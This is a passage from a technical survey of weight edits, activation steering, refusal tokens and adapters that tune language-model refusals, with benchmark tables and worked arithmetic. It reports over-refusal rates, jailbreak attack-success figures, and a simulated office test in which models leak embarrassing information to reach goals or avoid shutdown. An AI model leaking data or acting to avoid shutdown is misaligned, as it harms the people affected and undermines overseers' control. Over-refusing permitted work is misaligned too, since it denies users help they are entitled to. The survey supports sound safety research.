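The dialogue style and the refusal of hate cancel, which leaves a vector that affects only violence. However, this takes two fine-tuning runs for every category, so it is only loosely "training-free". The effects of training would also have to meet the disentanglement condition that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues describe to cancel this neatly. Joad and colleagues found that the refusal directions for hate speech and crime are highly similar, which suggests that two kinds of harm may not meet it. Another option is to train an adapter to follow a written policy.

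### Safety Arithmetic: a smaller edit followed by steering

A safety vector also contains changes that have little to do with safety, such as those that reflect the style of the training examples. In *Safety Arithmetic*, Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024) try to remove these by keeping only the vector's largest changes, and then add activation steering.

The first stage computes a harm vector, which is the weights of a less safe copy minus the weights of the chat model. Subtracting this vector is the same as adding a safety vector. Before subtracting it, the method keeps the 10% of its entries furthest from zero and sets the rest to zero. Keeping more entries significantly lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge.

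The second stage uses about 30 harmful questions, each paired once with a safe answer and once with a harmful one. For each version, the team records the activations at the last token in every layer. The steering vector v is the main direction along which the safe and harmful versions differ. They add it at every layer and token position, and then scale each activation back to its original length:

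x′ = (x + αv) × ‖x‖ ÷ ‖x + αv‖

If x is (3, 4) and αv is (5, 2), the sum is (8, 6), which has length 10. Halving it gives (4, 3), which has the same length as x but points more in the direction of v. The scaling stops the activations from growing, but a large α can still erase most of the prompt's content.

The team measured the share of harmful requests that obtained a harmful answer from two 7-billion-parameter chat models, using the test sets AdvBench and HEx-PHI:

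| Change to the model | Llama 2, AdvBench | Llama 2, HEx-PHI | Mistral, AdvBench | Mistral, HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 42.4% | 61.0% | 54.5% |
| Whole harm vector subtracted | 21.7% | 39.7% | 63.1% | 57.6% |
| Largest 10% subtracted | 12.9% | 24.8% | 39.8% | 40.0% |
| Steering only | 14.6% | 23.9% | 44.2% | 47.6% |
| Both stages | 6.2% | 11.8% | 24.2% | 35.2% |

Subtracting the whole vector had little effect and was slightly harmful in three of the four tests, but subtracting only its largest entries worked. This advantage was less consistent on three models that other developers had fine-tuned for maths or code. On AdvBench, the smaller edit was clearly better for one and slightly worse for the other two. Steering and the weight edit can also depend on each other. Steering alone left the rate of harmful answers from one maths model, WizardMath, unchanged at 79.6%. The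 weight edit alone reduced it to 51.4%, and both together to 37.7%.

Steering did not bring a matching rise in false refusals. The refusal rate on harmless XSTest questions fell from 17.8% to 8.7% for Llama 2 and also fell for all three fine-tuned models. For Mistral, it rose from 5.2% to 5.7%. These rates all match whole numbers of questions out of 230, so Mistral's increase is one question. Steering may have mostly avoided adding false refusals because the vector contrasts safe answers with harmful ones, rather than refusals with compliance. That would matter only if many of the safe answers weren't refusals.

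Hazra and colleagues also limited the edit to one part of a model. They first wrote a harmless new fact into Llama 2, which raised the rate of harmful answers on AdvBench from 19.8% to 25.2%. They then subtracted the harm vector only in the altered layer and the layers on either side, and applied steering. Harmful answers fell to 6%, while false refusals stayed at 16.1%.

### LSSF: keeping only the safety directions

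The largest entries of a safety vector aren't necessarily the ones that matter for safety. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, select directions instead of individual entries:

1. They run the aligned model on 128 harmful requests, together with its own refusals, and record the output of each linear layer.
2. They use singular value decomposition to find the main directions in which each layer's outputs vary.
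3. They keep the strongest directions as the columns of a matrix U and project the safety vector onto them: δ′ = UUᵀδ.
4. They add a multiple of δ′ to the fine-tuned model.

Suppose one column of a layer's safety vector is (3, 4), and (1, 0) is the layer's only safety direction. The projection keeps (3, 0) and discards (0, 4). The method assumes that the discarded part is mostly side effects.

The number of directions kept differs between layers. If σᵢ is the strength of direction i, its share of the variation is pᵢ = σᵢ² ÷ Σσ². The team keeps directions, strongest first, until their sum of −pᵢ ln pᵢ exceeds a chosen fraction of the total for all directions. With shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the terms are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23. The first direction accounts for 70% of the variation but only 31% of the sum of the three terms. If the chosen fraction is 50%, the rule keeps two directions, whereas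 a rule based on the shares would keep one.

The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on three tasks and compared LSSF with RESTA. Each cell below gives task performance, then the share of CatQA's harmful questions that the model refused. Performance is accuracy for the first two tasks and BLEU for the medical task. BLEU measures how closely the wording matches reference answers.

| Fine-tuning task | No repair | RESTA | LSSF |
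|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying news articles | 0.86 / 12% | 0.69 / 72% | 0.85 / 100% |
| Classifying questions by topic | 0.63 / 12% | 0.25 / 62% | 0.64 / 99% |
| Answering medical questions | 0.44 / 12% | 0.18 / 97% | 0.42 / 99% |

RESTA damaged these models far more than it had damaged Llama 2. The difference was smaller on Qwen2.5 7B, where RESTA lowered accuracy by at most 5 points. The test is hard because the fine-tuning data apparently included some harmful examples, which would explain why the unrepaired models refused so little. The main results also don't report how often the models refused harmless requests. A model that refuses nearly every harmful question could have become too cautious in conversation without getting worse at sorting news articles.

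A second experiment gives better evidence that the projection removes side effects. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B further to resist jailbreaks, which raised its refusal rate on AdvBench from 87% to 98%. But its score on a set of hard reasoning tasks fell from 68.3 to 20, and its instruction-following score fell from 81.7 to 35. The team then projected the difference between the two models' weights and added the result to the original weights. The resulting model also refused 98% of the time, and it scored 68.5 on reasoning and 81.9 on instruction following.

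This separates safety from general ability, but not one kind of harm from another. The studio could build U from hateful requests alone, but if the directions for different harms overlap as much as Shah and colleagues found, U would also capture much of the model's response to violence.

### Writing a steering direction into a layer

Activation steering and weight arithmetic are closely related, and the connection is easiest to see in a single linear layer. The layer multiplies its input h by a matrix of weights W:

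y = Wh

Steering replaces y with y + αs, where s is the steering direction. If the layer has a bias, a stored vector that it adds to every output, adding αs to the bias has exactly the same effect. Without a bias, an operator can change W by the product of two vectors:

W′ = W + αskᵀ

y′ = W′h = y + α(k · h)s

Multiplying out the first line gives the second. As in ordinary steering, the shift always lies along s, and an edit limited to one output direction like this is called rank one. But the size of the shift now depends on the input through k · h, and if k · h is negative, the shift reverses direction. The choice of k therefore determines which inputs the edit affects.

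### Rank-One Safety Injection

In *Turning the Spell Around*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) use this edit to strengthen refusal. They compute a refusal direction from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions and rescale it to length 1. They then edit every matrix that writes to the residual stream.

The vector k is the average of the rows of W. Each row produces one entry of the output, so k · h equals the average of the output's entries. Suppose the rows are (1, 2) and (3, 0), so k = (2, 1), and let s = (0.6, 0.8) and α = 0.1.

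| Input h | Output before | k · h | Shift | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (3, 3) | 3 | (0.18, 0.24) | (3.18, 3.24) |
| (1, −3) | (−5, 3) | −1 | (−0.06, −0.08) | (−5.06, 2.92) |

The edit moves the first output towards refusal and the second away from it. The formula allows both, so the method works only if the movements towards refusal outweigh those away from it.

In practice, they usually did. The team measured refusals of CatQA's harmful questions and compliance with 512 ordinary instructions:

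| Model | Harmful questions refused | Ordinary instructions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Yi 6B | 81.3% → 99.5% | 99.6% → 97.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 79.5% → 92.7% | 99.2% → 95.9% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 90.4% → 99.3% | 98.6% → 91.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.8% → 100% | 100% → 99.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2% → 99.1% | 99.6% → 99.6% |

Most of the larger models had little room to improve on these questions, but disguised requests left more. On one set of disguised requests, the edit reduced Qwen2.5 7B's attack success rate from 90.7% to 36.7%. The compliance figures probably understate over-refusal, since ordinary instructions rarely resemble harmful ones. Questions such as those in XSTest would be a harder test.

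Abu Shairah and colleagues also restored refusals in models that other developers had trained to answer everything. Such a model's activations differ little between harmful and harmless prompts, so while recording them, the team added a system prompt telling the model to refuse harmful requests, then removed it before testing. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, refusals rose from 50% to 86%. When the team computed the direction without the system prompt, refusals fell to 33.6%.

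### LLM-VA: tying answers to the model's own judgement

Rank-One Safety Injection pushes the model towards refusal in general. In *LLM-VA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to correct both harmful answers and false refusals with the same edit. They train linear classifiers to find two directions in each layer's output. Direction a separates requests the model answers from those it refuses, and direction b separates benign requests from harmful ones. The two directions were nearly at right angles in all 12 models they tested, which fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

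The edit makes the answer score depend on the benign score:

a · y′ = c(b · y)

Here c adjusts for the different spreads of the two scores. With a scaled to length 1, the smallest change to the weights that achieves this is

W′ = W + a(cb − a)ᵀW

The last term replaces the old answer score with the benign score. Suppose c is 1, the directions are exactly at right angles, and the model answers when its answer score is positive.

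| Request | Answer and benign scores before | Scores after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, wrongly answered | 0.8, −0.5 | −0.5, −0.5: refused |
| Harmless, wrongly refused | −0.3, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.6: answered |
| Harmful, misjudged as benign but refused | −0.4, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.2: answered |

The edit corrects the first two mistakes, which no fixed steering vector could do with one setting. But it creates a new mistake in the third row, because the model can no longer refuse a request it has misjudged. The shift is a linear function of the activation, as in AlphaSteer, so a matrix can store it. The threshold in CAST isn't linear, so no single edit of this kind can reproduce it.

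Changing one layer alters what later layers receive, so LLM-VA recomputes the directions and repeats the edit up to 30 times. The researchers tested it on four sets of 50 prompts, chosen because unmodified models tended to get them wrong. On average, attack success fell by 18.5 points and over-refusal by 22 points. F1, which here rewards answering benign requests and penalises answering harmful ones, rose from 0.56 to 0.77, 11.45% higher than AlphaSteer's score. LLM-VA was the best method on eight of the 12 models.

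The edit mostly corrected whichever mistake a model made more often. Llama 3.1 8B started with 7% attack success and 53% over-refusal, and the edit mainly reduced its false refusals. Mistral 7B started with 81% attack success and 29% over-refusal, and the edit mainly reduced its harmful answers. More repetitions didn't always help. A small Phi-4 model did best at 19 repetitions and then got worse. Results on test sets not used to build the edit also varied between models.

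Zhang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge two limits that matter to the studio. The method classifies every request as either benign or toxic, without distinguishing kinds of harm, and it has no setting for operators who care more about one type of mistake than the other. Replacing b with a direction for "not hateful" wouldn't solve the first problem, because the decision to answer would then depend on hate speech alone and the model would start answering requests about fraud.

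### Steer2Edit: a different edit for each component

Both of these methods edit whole matrices. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, edit each attention head and each neuron separately, on the theory that only a few of them control a given behaviour. For a component with weights W and a steering direction v of length 1, they choose k to lie along Wᵀv. Then k · h is proportional to v · y, the component's own contribution to the behaviour, and the edit becomes

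y′ = y + μ(v · y)v

where μ is the strength of the edit divided by the length of Wᵀv. If a head contributes 0.5 in the direction of refusal and μ is 1, it now contributes 1. If it contributes nothing for a particular input, the edit does nothing. This makes the edit depend on the prompt without a separate detector.

The strength λ for each component depends on g, the cosine similarity between v and the component's average output:

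λ = sign(g) × max(|g| − t, 0) ÷ u

The threshold t and the divisor u come from settings that the operator tunes on held-out data. With t = 0.2 and u = 0.3, a head with g = 0.5 gets a strength of 1, and a head with g = 0.1 is unchanged. A head with g = −0.35 usually works against refusal. It gets a strength of −0.5, which weakens its output in that direction.

The method raised the refusal rate of Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model from 49.9% to 88.2% on harmful requests disguised by two automated attacks, but average accuracy on maths, programming and common-sense questions fell from 35.5% to 28%. At equal accuracy, the method was 17.2% better on safety than the strongest activation steering method tested, although one simpler steering method came close on Mistral 7B.

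Replacing k with the average input makes the edit depend less on the prompt. With this change, Llama 2 refused about as often, but its accuracy fell to 21.8%. Removing the rule that leaves weakly related components unchanged made the model stop refusing almost completely and lowered its accuracy to 6.3%. Training a rank-one adapter on examples of refusals from the same data had almost no effect, while fine-tuning all the weights often led to over-refusal.

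Sun and colleagues found that the safety edits mainly changed a few attention heads, whereas edits that shortened a model's reasoning were spread over many neurons. This difference helps to separate safety from other behaviours, but it may not help to separate violence from hate speech, because Kasliwal and colleagues found that largely the same parts of a model handle refusals of several kinds of harm.

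### Turning an adapter into a steering vector

The conversion also works in the other direction. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, start with adapters that have already learned a behaviour and derive steering vectors from them. If ΔW is an adapter's update to one linear layer and s is now the strength at which the operator applies it, the output is

y′ = (W + sΔW)h = y + s(ΔW h)

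The adapter therefore shifts the output by ΔW h for each unit of strength. This shift depends on the input, whereas a steering vector has to be the same for every prompt, so the team takes the average over a set of prompts:

v = mean(ΔW h)

Suppose ΔW has the rows (0, 1) and (2, 0), and two prompts give the inputs (1, 1) and (3, 1). The adapter shifts their outputs by (1, 2) and (1, 6). The steering vector is the average of these shifts, (1, 4), so in the second coordinate it shifts the first prompt's output by 2 too much and the second prompt's output by 2 too little.

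In a full model, the shift also passes through later layers that aren't linear. The team therefore calculates how quickly the activations at a chosen layer change as the strength s starts to rise from zero, and treats that rate as constant. This is the first-order approximation in the name. For a single adapter, this approximation's error is at most a constant times s², where the constant measures how sharply the activations curve as s changes. Averaging over prompts adds a separate error, which grows with how much the adapter's effect varies between prompts.

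With several adapters, the operator gets one vector for each and adds them at separate strengths:

x′ = x + s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + …

Kunda and colleagues report that these vectors control single behaviours and combinations more accurately than existing steering methods. They also developed a way of merging adapters that keeps approximation errors small by adding correction terms for combinations of adapters, such as s₁s₂R for the first two, where R is a small trained matrix. This improves the vectors further but requires more training.

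If the studio had one adapter for fictional violence and another for hate speech, it could convert both to vectors and set their strengths separately for each request, which permanently edited weights don't allow. But the vectors would be no more selective than the adapters. If both adapters made the model more cautious in general, both vectors would too.

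## Refusal tokens and adapters trained once and adjusted at inference

An adapter requires training, but an operator can then change its strength as easily as a steering vector's. Refusal tokens also require training only once, after which an operator sets the safety boundary by choosing a number at inference. The training takes more compute than calculating a difference in means, but it can teach a model to handle different kinds of refusal separately.

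### Refusal tokens

Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to begin each reply with a marker that shows whether the reply is a refusal. In the training data, refusals start with a "refuse" token and all other replies with a "respond" token. The model learns to produce one of the two first, and the rest of the reply usually matches it. Because the model gives the refuse token a probability, an operator can set a threshold T:

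Refuse if p(refuse token | prompt) > T

Lowering T produces more refusals and raising it produces fewer. In one example, the model was asked when George Orwell wrote *The Invisible Man*. At a low threshold, it rejected the premise and named H. G. Wells as the author. At a high threshold, it answered that Orwell wrote the book in 1952. Without such a token, developers usually have to change the share of refusals in the training data and retrain the model to get a different refusal rate.

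The team also trained a version with a separate refusal token for each of CoCoNot's five categories: safety, humanising, incomplete, indeterminate and "unsupported" (beyond the model's abilities).

### A worked threshold example

Suppose the game studio trains a model with a violence token, a hate speech token and a respond token. It wants fewer refusals of violence, so it sets that threshold at 80%, and it sets the threshold for hate speech at 10%. The rule has two steps:

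1. Find the more probable of the two refusal tokens. If its probability exceeds the threshold for its category, the model refuses.
2. Otherwise, block that token and let the model produce the more probable of the other two.

The probabilities below are invented. Without thresholds, the model produces whichever token is most probable.

| Prompt | Violence | Hate speech | Respond | No thresholds | With thresholds |
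|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gangster threatens a rival | 60% | 5% | 35% | Refused | Answered |
| How to injure a real person | 90% | 2% | 8% | Refused | Refused |
| A character abuses another over his religion | 15% | 70% | 15% | Refused | Refused |
| A veiled insult to an ethnic group | 10% | 30% | 60% | Answered | Refused |
| A priest and a rabbi debate scripture | 3% | 12% | 85% | Answered | Refused |
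| A gangster's threat includes an ethnic slur | 70% | 12% | 18% | Refused | Answered |

The first four rows give the results the studio wants. The scripture debate is a new false refusal, caused by the low threshold. The last row is wrong because the token probabilities have to add up to 100%, so a high probability for violence leaves little for hate speech, however hateful the line is. The studio could fix this by checking the hate speech threshold first, since the hate speech token's 12% is above the 10% threshold.

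Like a fixed steering vector, a threshold can't reorder prompts within a category, but here each category has its own setting.

### Results on CoCoNot

Jain and colleagues tested the models on 1,000 requests that call for refusal and 379 harmless ones that resemble them. They lowered the threshold to 0.1 for humanising and indeterminate requests, the two categories their models tended to refuse least often. For comparison, they applied the same threshold to the model with a single refusal token. The table gives refusal rates.

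| Setting | Humanising | Indeterminate | Incomplete | Safety | Unsupported | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category tokens, no threshold | 85.2% | 85.6% | 88.8% | 99.2% | 85.4% | 11.6% |
| Category tokens, 0.1 for two categories | 90.1% | 93.6% | 90.1% | 98.7% | 89.2% | 11.9% |
| Single token, no threshold | 87.8% | 85.8% | 90.7% | 99.5% | 90.4% | 13.3% |
| Single token, 0.1 | 93.8% | 88.5% | 95.0% | 100% | 94.8% | 22.8% |

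With category tokens, refusals in the two target categories rose by an average of 6.5 points, and refusals of harmless requests rose by about one question. Category precision, with the two categories together as the target, was 0.78, compared with 0.59 for the single token. Both scores overstate precision because safety refusals were already close to 100% and could hardly rise further. The team also chose the thresholds using the same test questions, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

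To reduce refusals, the team blocked the category tokens one at a time. Refusals fell in the matching category with little change in the others, but blocking the humanising token hardly reduced refusals of humanising requests. Many of those requests also fit another category, so the model often produced a different refusal token. A request for stock tips, for example, might call for current prices, the user's portfolio or financial advice that the model should not give.

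The token doesn't always determine whether the model refuses. When the single-token model produced the respond token, it still refused 46 times out of 323. When it produced the refuse token, it answered 29 times out of 1,048, often with a disclaimer that it has no opinions followed by a summary of what others think. The probabilities are also poorly calibrated, with an average gap of 27 points between predicted and actual refusal rates, so an operator has to measure the effect of a given threshold.

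Blocking the tokens also removed more correct refusals than mistaken ones. On XSTest, blocking all the category tokens cut full refusals of safe questions from 12% to 6.8% and refusals of unsafe questions from 88.5% to 72.5%. With the single token, the rates fell from 16.4% to 5.6% for safe questions and from 90.5% to 63.5% for unsafe ones.

Much of the drop in false refusals came from the training examples. A model trained on about 10,000 CoCoNot refusals refused 31.8% of the harmless requests. Adding about 1,000 harmless look-alikes with proper answers lowered this to 18.2%, and adding the single refusal token lowered it further to 13.3%. Look-alikes with proper answers also keep refusals from spreading. Another model, trained to refuse only questions about current or future events, began to refuse about 15% of ordinary trivia questions, up from almost none. Adding answerable questions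 about dated events prevented this.

CoCoNot's main limitation for the studio is that it has one token for all safety refusals. The results show that a model can learn to distinguish safety refusals from refusals over missing information, which is easier than distinguishing violence from hate speech. The studio would have to label its own refusals by kind of harm, add permitted scenes that resemble forbidden ones, and fine-tune the model once.

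### Category directions in a model with refusal tokens

Alagharu, Singh and colleagues (2026) combined this training with activation steering in *From Refusal Tokens to Refusal Control*. In the residual stream of a Llama 3 8B model fine-tuned with category tokens, they found separable directions that matched the categories, and they used these directions in two steering methods.

The first method computes a steering vector for each category and uses a linear probe to decide whether to steer towards refusal or away from it. The same vectors can increase refusals of harmful prompts and reduce refusals of harmless ones, which a fixed shift can't do. But a probe error does more damage than a missed detection in CAST, which leaves the model unchanged. If the probe misclassifies a harmful request as harmless, steering can make the model answer it when it would otherwise have refused.

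The second method combines the category directions into a single intervention. It first whitens the activations, rescaling them to vary equally in every direction. Suppose activations vary ten times as much along the first axis as along the second, and the directions for two categories are (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine similarity is 99 ÷ 101, or 0.98. Dividing the first coordinate by 10 gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles. A few dominant axes could likewise explain part of the high similarity that Joad and colleagues found between hate speech and crime. However, whitening also magnifies noise along axes where activations vary little.

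The code, which Alagharu published under the name RishabSA (2026), computes the shift as

U(Vᵀz)

where z represents the activation. V measures how much of each basis direction is present, and U turns those amounts into a shift. The number of basis directions is small, so the operation is "low-rank". Training fits the operator to a refusal objective, along with a KL divergence term, which measures how much the model's predictions change.

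Alagharu and colleagues report that both methods reduced refusals of benign prompts and increased refusals of harmful ones across several benchmarks. The low-rank version also worked on other variants of the same architecture without further training. These gains are overall, so they don't show that the methods can adjust refusals in one category without affecting the others. The low-rank version is less suited to this because it merges the categories into one control.

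The documentation gives violence, illegal activity and self-harm as examples of categories with their own tokens. However, the model comes from the University of Maryland group that developed refusal tokens, and the category-token model Jain and colleagues describe has only the five CoCoNot tokens. If this is the same model, its directions separate safety from other reasons for refusing, but not one kind of harm from another.

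### Whether the training created the separation

Alagharu and colleagues attribute the separable directions to the fine-tuning. There is a good mathematical reason to expect some effect. Leaving aside a rescaling step, a model scores each possible next token by multiplying its final activation x by a stored vector u for that token. The difference between the scores of two category tokens is

score₁ − score₂ = (u₁ − u₂) · x

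The model can predict the right token only if its activations for different categories differ along u₁ − u₂. Training on category tokens therefore separates the categories' activations, at least in the last layer.

But Joad and colleagues computed directions for the same CoCoNot categories in ordinary models, and these also differed, so some separation exists without this training. The fine-tuning may have strengthened it.

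Training with category tokens may also have changed how the model uses these directions. In ordinary models, steering along almost any of them increased refusals generally, apparently through a shared core of features. In the model with category tokens, blocking one token mostly affected refusals in that token's category. Because the two results come from different interventions, they don't prove that the training made the directions themselves more selective.

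Part of the separation could also come from how the team collected the activations. The code appends category tokens to the prompts used for extracting steering vectors and records activations at the final token. If that final token is the category token, activations will differ between categories simply because the tokens differ. A fairer test would leave the category tokens out of the prompts and compare two copies of Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on the same refusals with and without category tokens. Transfer to variants that never had refusal-token training would also suggest that the directions don't depend on that training.

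### Steering that varies from token to token

An ordinary steering vector adds the same shift at every token. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) compared this with the effect of a prompt. They ran a model on the same reply with and without an added instruction, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The instruction shifted the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others.

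They proposed a steering method that reproduces this pattern by calculating the strength from each token's own activation:

x′ = x + α · ReLU(w · x + b) · v

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so it acts as a gate. Training sets the direction v, the gate's weights w and the offset b. Suppose w is (1, 0), b is −2, v is (0, 1) and α is 1. For a token with the activation (1, 4), the gate's input is 1 − 2 = −1, so the activation stays the same. An activation of (3, 4) shifts by (0, 1), and one of (5, 4) shifts by (0, 3).

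This should work because a later token draws on the instruction through attention, and its own activation helps determine how strongly it attends to the instruction. The activation should therefore contain information about how much the instruction will affect that token. The method also assumes that the instruction's effect lies along one direction, which Heyman and Vandeputte acknowledge isn't true of every instruction.

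In the most direct version, training makes the steered activations match those of the prompted model. Training also adds a penalty if the gate's outputs sum to less than 1 over a whole reply, because a gate that is closed everywhere would stop learning. The method outperformed existing activation steering methods on three benchmarks, and on two of them it also compared well with prompting.

This gate makes a graded decision at every token, unlike CAST, which makes one yes-or-no decision for the whole prompt. The gate could therefore respond to harmful material that first appears in the middle of a reply, if it was trained to recognise such material.

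### Constitutional adapters

In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) used both ReLU-gated steering and low-rank adapters to make models more cautious. They first trained on refused harmful requests and successful jailbreaks, but the results generalised poorly to new jailbreaks. They then trained on stories and conversations that illustrate good conduct and contain no harmful requests or jailbreaks.

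The corpus was based on the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, a long document about values and behaviour. Claude Opus 5 extracted principles from it, invented situations that test them, and wrote documents in which an AI acts on them. After filtering, the corpus had 18,281 documents and about 45 million tokens. Nearly 90% were stories, and the rest were conversations in which an assistant gives advice.

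Training on this material teaches a model the style of the documents as well as their values. To remove the style, Lowet and Kurzeja made a control corpus of 18,289 documents in almost the same way, but based it on an invented handbook about careful work. Its advice concerns subjects such as gardening and travel, with no ethics or safety. They trained an adapter on each corpus from the same starting values and subtracted one from the other:

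W′ = W + α(ΔW_constitution − ΔW_control)

If the first adapter raises a weight by 0.5 and the second raises it by 0.2, the difference is 0.3. This subtraction is task arithmetic, used here to cancel what the two corpora have in common. It works only if the corpora differ mainly in their values. At first, a third of the system prompts in the constitution corpus opened with the label "Deployment context:", so the team limited that phrase and similar ones to less than 1% of the documents.

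In ReLU-gated steering, the gates aren't linear, so subtracting their weights would not subtract their effects. The team instead computes both shifts from the same activation and adds the difference. In either form, the intervention has about 330,000 to 430,000 parameters, compared with four billion in the model. They trained it on the base model and applied it unchanged to the chat version.

### Gains in long conversations

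Most of the tests used Qwen3.5 4B, with three training runs for each intervention. The table gives averages over those runs. The first row shows the unmodified model's rates, and the other rows show changes in percentage points. Negative changes are better for attack success but worse for coding and tool use.

| Method | Attack success, single-turn | Attack success, multi-turn | False refusals on XSTest | Coding | Tool use |
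|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 35% | 97% | 5% | 46% | 78% |
| Safety system prompt | −22 | −4 | +5 | −1 | −1 |
| Constitution system prompt | −23 | −2 | +8 | −1 | −7 |
| Refusal vector | −24 | −8 | +10 | −2 | −1 |
| ReLU steering, control subtracted | −23 | −30 | +21 | −8 | −13 |
| Adapter, control subtracted | −31 | −30 | +19 | −21 | −14 |

On disguised requests in a single message, a short system prompt worked about as well as ReLU steering, and the adapter did somewhat better. But in conversations where an automated attacker adapted over many turns, the two constitutional methods lowered attack success by nearly four times as much as the refusal vector did. The model still gave harmful answers in about two-thirds of these attacks, and results varied widely between training runs. On one of the two multi-turn tests, ReLU steering lowered attack success by 3.5 points in one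 run and 28.2 in another.

System prompts also gave less protection as the context grew longer. Lowet and Kurzeja placed up to 65,536 tokens from a 1908 book about horses between the instructions and a disguised request. With enough text, the model did worse than it did with the same text and no system prompt. The refusal vector and the constitutional methods remained effective because they act at every token. This matters to the studio because a player may talk to the same character for hours, while the written policy is at the very start of the conversation.

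Subtracting the control roughly doubled the protection in multi-turn conversations, from about 15 points to 30. This may be because the control had learned to comply. By itself, it generally made the model more vulnerable to single-turn attacks and reduced false refusals on one of the two test sets, so subtracting it might just add refusal. Lowet and Kurzeja report two results that count against this explanation. The control's steering directions were almost at right angles to the refusal direction, and applying the control in reverse also weakened the model's protection. The second result is more persuasive, because directions at right angles can still affect each other in later layers.

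The constitutional methods also changed behavior other than refusals. In simulated office work, where the model could leak embarrassing information to reach its goal or avoid being shut down, the adapter reduced leaks from 39% of responses to about 3%. The result for ReLU steering is harder to interpret because its control version, whose corpus contained no ethics, reduced leaks by about 24 points. That control also reduced tool-use accuracy by 33 points, and the test counts a leak only if the model carries it out with a tool, so a model that uses its tools badly will seem better behaved. The evidence for the adapter is stronger because its control didn't reduce leaks.

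### Costs in false refusals, coding and tool use

Lowet and Kurzeja found that the refusal vector and the constitutional methods both raised false refusals by 10 to 18 points, averaged over XSTest and a harder set called OR-Bench-Hard. The average obscures a difference between the methods because the unmodified model already refused 76% of the harmless prompts in the harder set, which left little room for an increase. On XSTest, the constitutional methods raised false refusals by about 20 points, twice as much as the refusal vector did. The increases for the three adapters ranged from 7 to 35 points, so a developer might have to train several and keep the best.

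The adapter also cut the share of programming tasks the model solved from 46% to 25%. Some of this drop may reflect refusals rather than lost skill. Adapters trained directly on the chat model often made it refuse programming tasks, and their drop was even larger. ReLU steering did less damage to coding, but both methods lowered tool-use scores by 13 or 14 points. Scores on general knowledge and school mathematics fell by 2 to 5 points.

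Subtracting the control reduced some of these losses. ReLU steering trained on the constitution alone lowered the tool-use score by about 29 points, more than twice as much as the version with the control subtracted. For the adapter, subtracting the control reduced the losses by only about 3 or 4 points in both coding and tool use.

The main patterns also appeared in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 E4B and Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, but the effects were somewhat smaller and less consistent. On Llama, ReLU steering with the control subtracted produced broken text in the office simulations.

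### Changing the strength

The constitutional methods have a natural setting of α = 1, the strength at which each part was trained. Because a refusal vector has no such default, the team had to search for a strength and chose 0.3. They then tested the constitutional methods at 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1.25, and the refusal vector at 0.15, 0.3 and 0.5.

As the strength increased, protection gradually improved, but the model answered fewer harmless questions. Against multi-turn attacks, the adapter gave a better balance than the refusal vector at every strength tested. ReLU steering gave more protection than the vector only at a strength of 1 or more, where it also caused more false refusals. The smooth trade-off is encouraging after the erratic results Siu and colleagues got with strong refusal vectors, but it covers a narrow range.

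Lowet and Kurzeja suggest that a provider could raise α when a monitor flags a conversation, making the model more careful without ending the exchange. A studio could likewise run a character at a low α for most players and raise it after repeated attempts to draw out hate speech. The character would then become more cautious about violence too, because a single α controls caution for all kinds of harm.

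In principle, the studio could make the subtraction narrower by writing two versions of its content policy that differ only in their treatment of hate speech, building a corpus from each, and subtracting the resulting adapters. Lowet and Kurzeja didn't try this, and at their scale every category would need two corpora of about 18,000 documents and two training runs. Refusal tokens need only one fine-tuning run for all the categories, if the developer can label each refusal.

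## Effects on capability and on other behaviour

Lowet and Kurzeja's constitutional methods made models more cautious, but also worse at coding and using tools. Activation steering often has similar side effects. Changes in behaviours other than the one being steered are called entanglement, and safety researchers' usual tests don't detect some of them. This matters to the game studio because a gangster who can threaten a rival is still a poor character if he flatters the player or keeps repeating himself.

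### Why a refusal vector changes other behaviour

Some of a model's behaviours share directions. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) suggest that models pack many concepts into fewer dimensions, so moving along one direction disturbs several concepts, but they did not test this explanation.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how common side effects are. They steered three models towards about 50 behaviours, one at a time, and scored every reply on 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a significant side effect. A typical side effect changed the score by 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. A single pattern, in which steering made replies more elaborate or more terse whatever its target, accounted for about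 64% of the variation.

The similarity between two directions was a poor guide to these effects. The best of five similarity measures explained only 23% of the variation. Side effects often depend on which of two behaviours is steered, and a symmetric similarity measure can't capture that. On Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A vector's similarity to the refusal direction also failed to predict how much it changed refusal. The high similarity between the hate speech and crime directions is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, and the studio can't assume that a vector is safe just because it is at right angles to the refusal direction.

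Ong and colleagues predicted side effects better by using unsteered text to estimate how a shift would carry through to later layers and what probes would detect there. Their method correctly predicted whether a major side effect would strengthen or weaken a behaviour in 68% to 78% of the cases it flagged. A studio could use it to decide which side effects to test first.

Activations are also spread unevenly. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* that features cluster in some directions, so a shift towards a cluster disturbs many of them at once, while a shift of the same length elsewhere may disturb few. Ordinary vector addition does not account for this difference.

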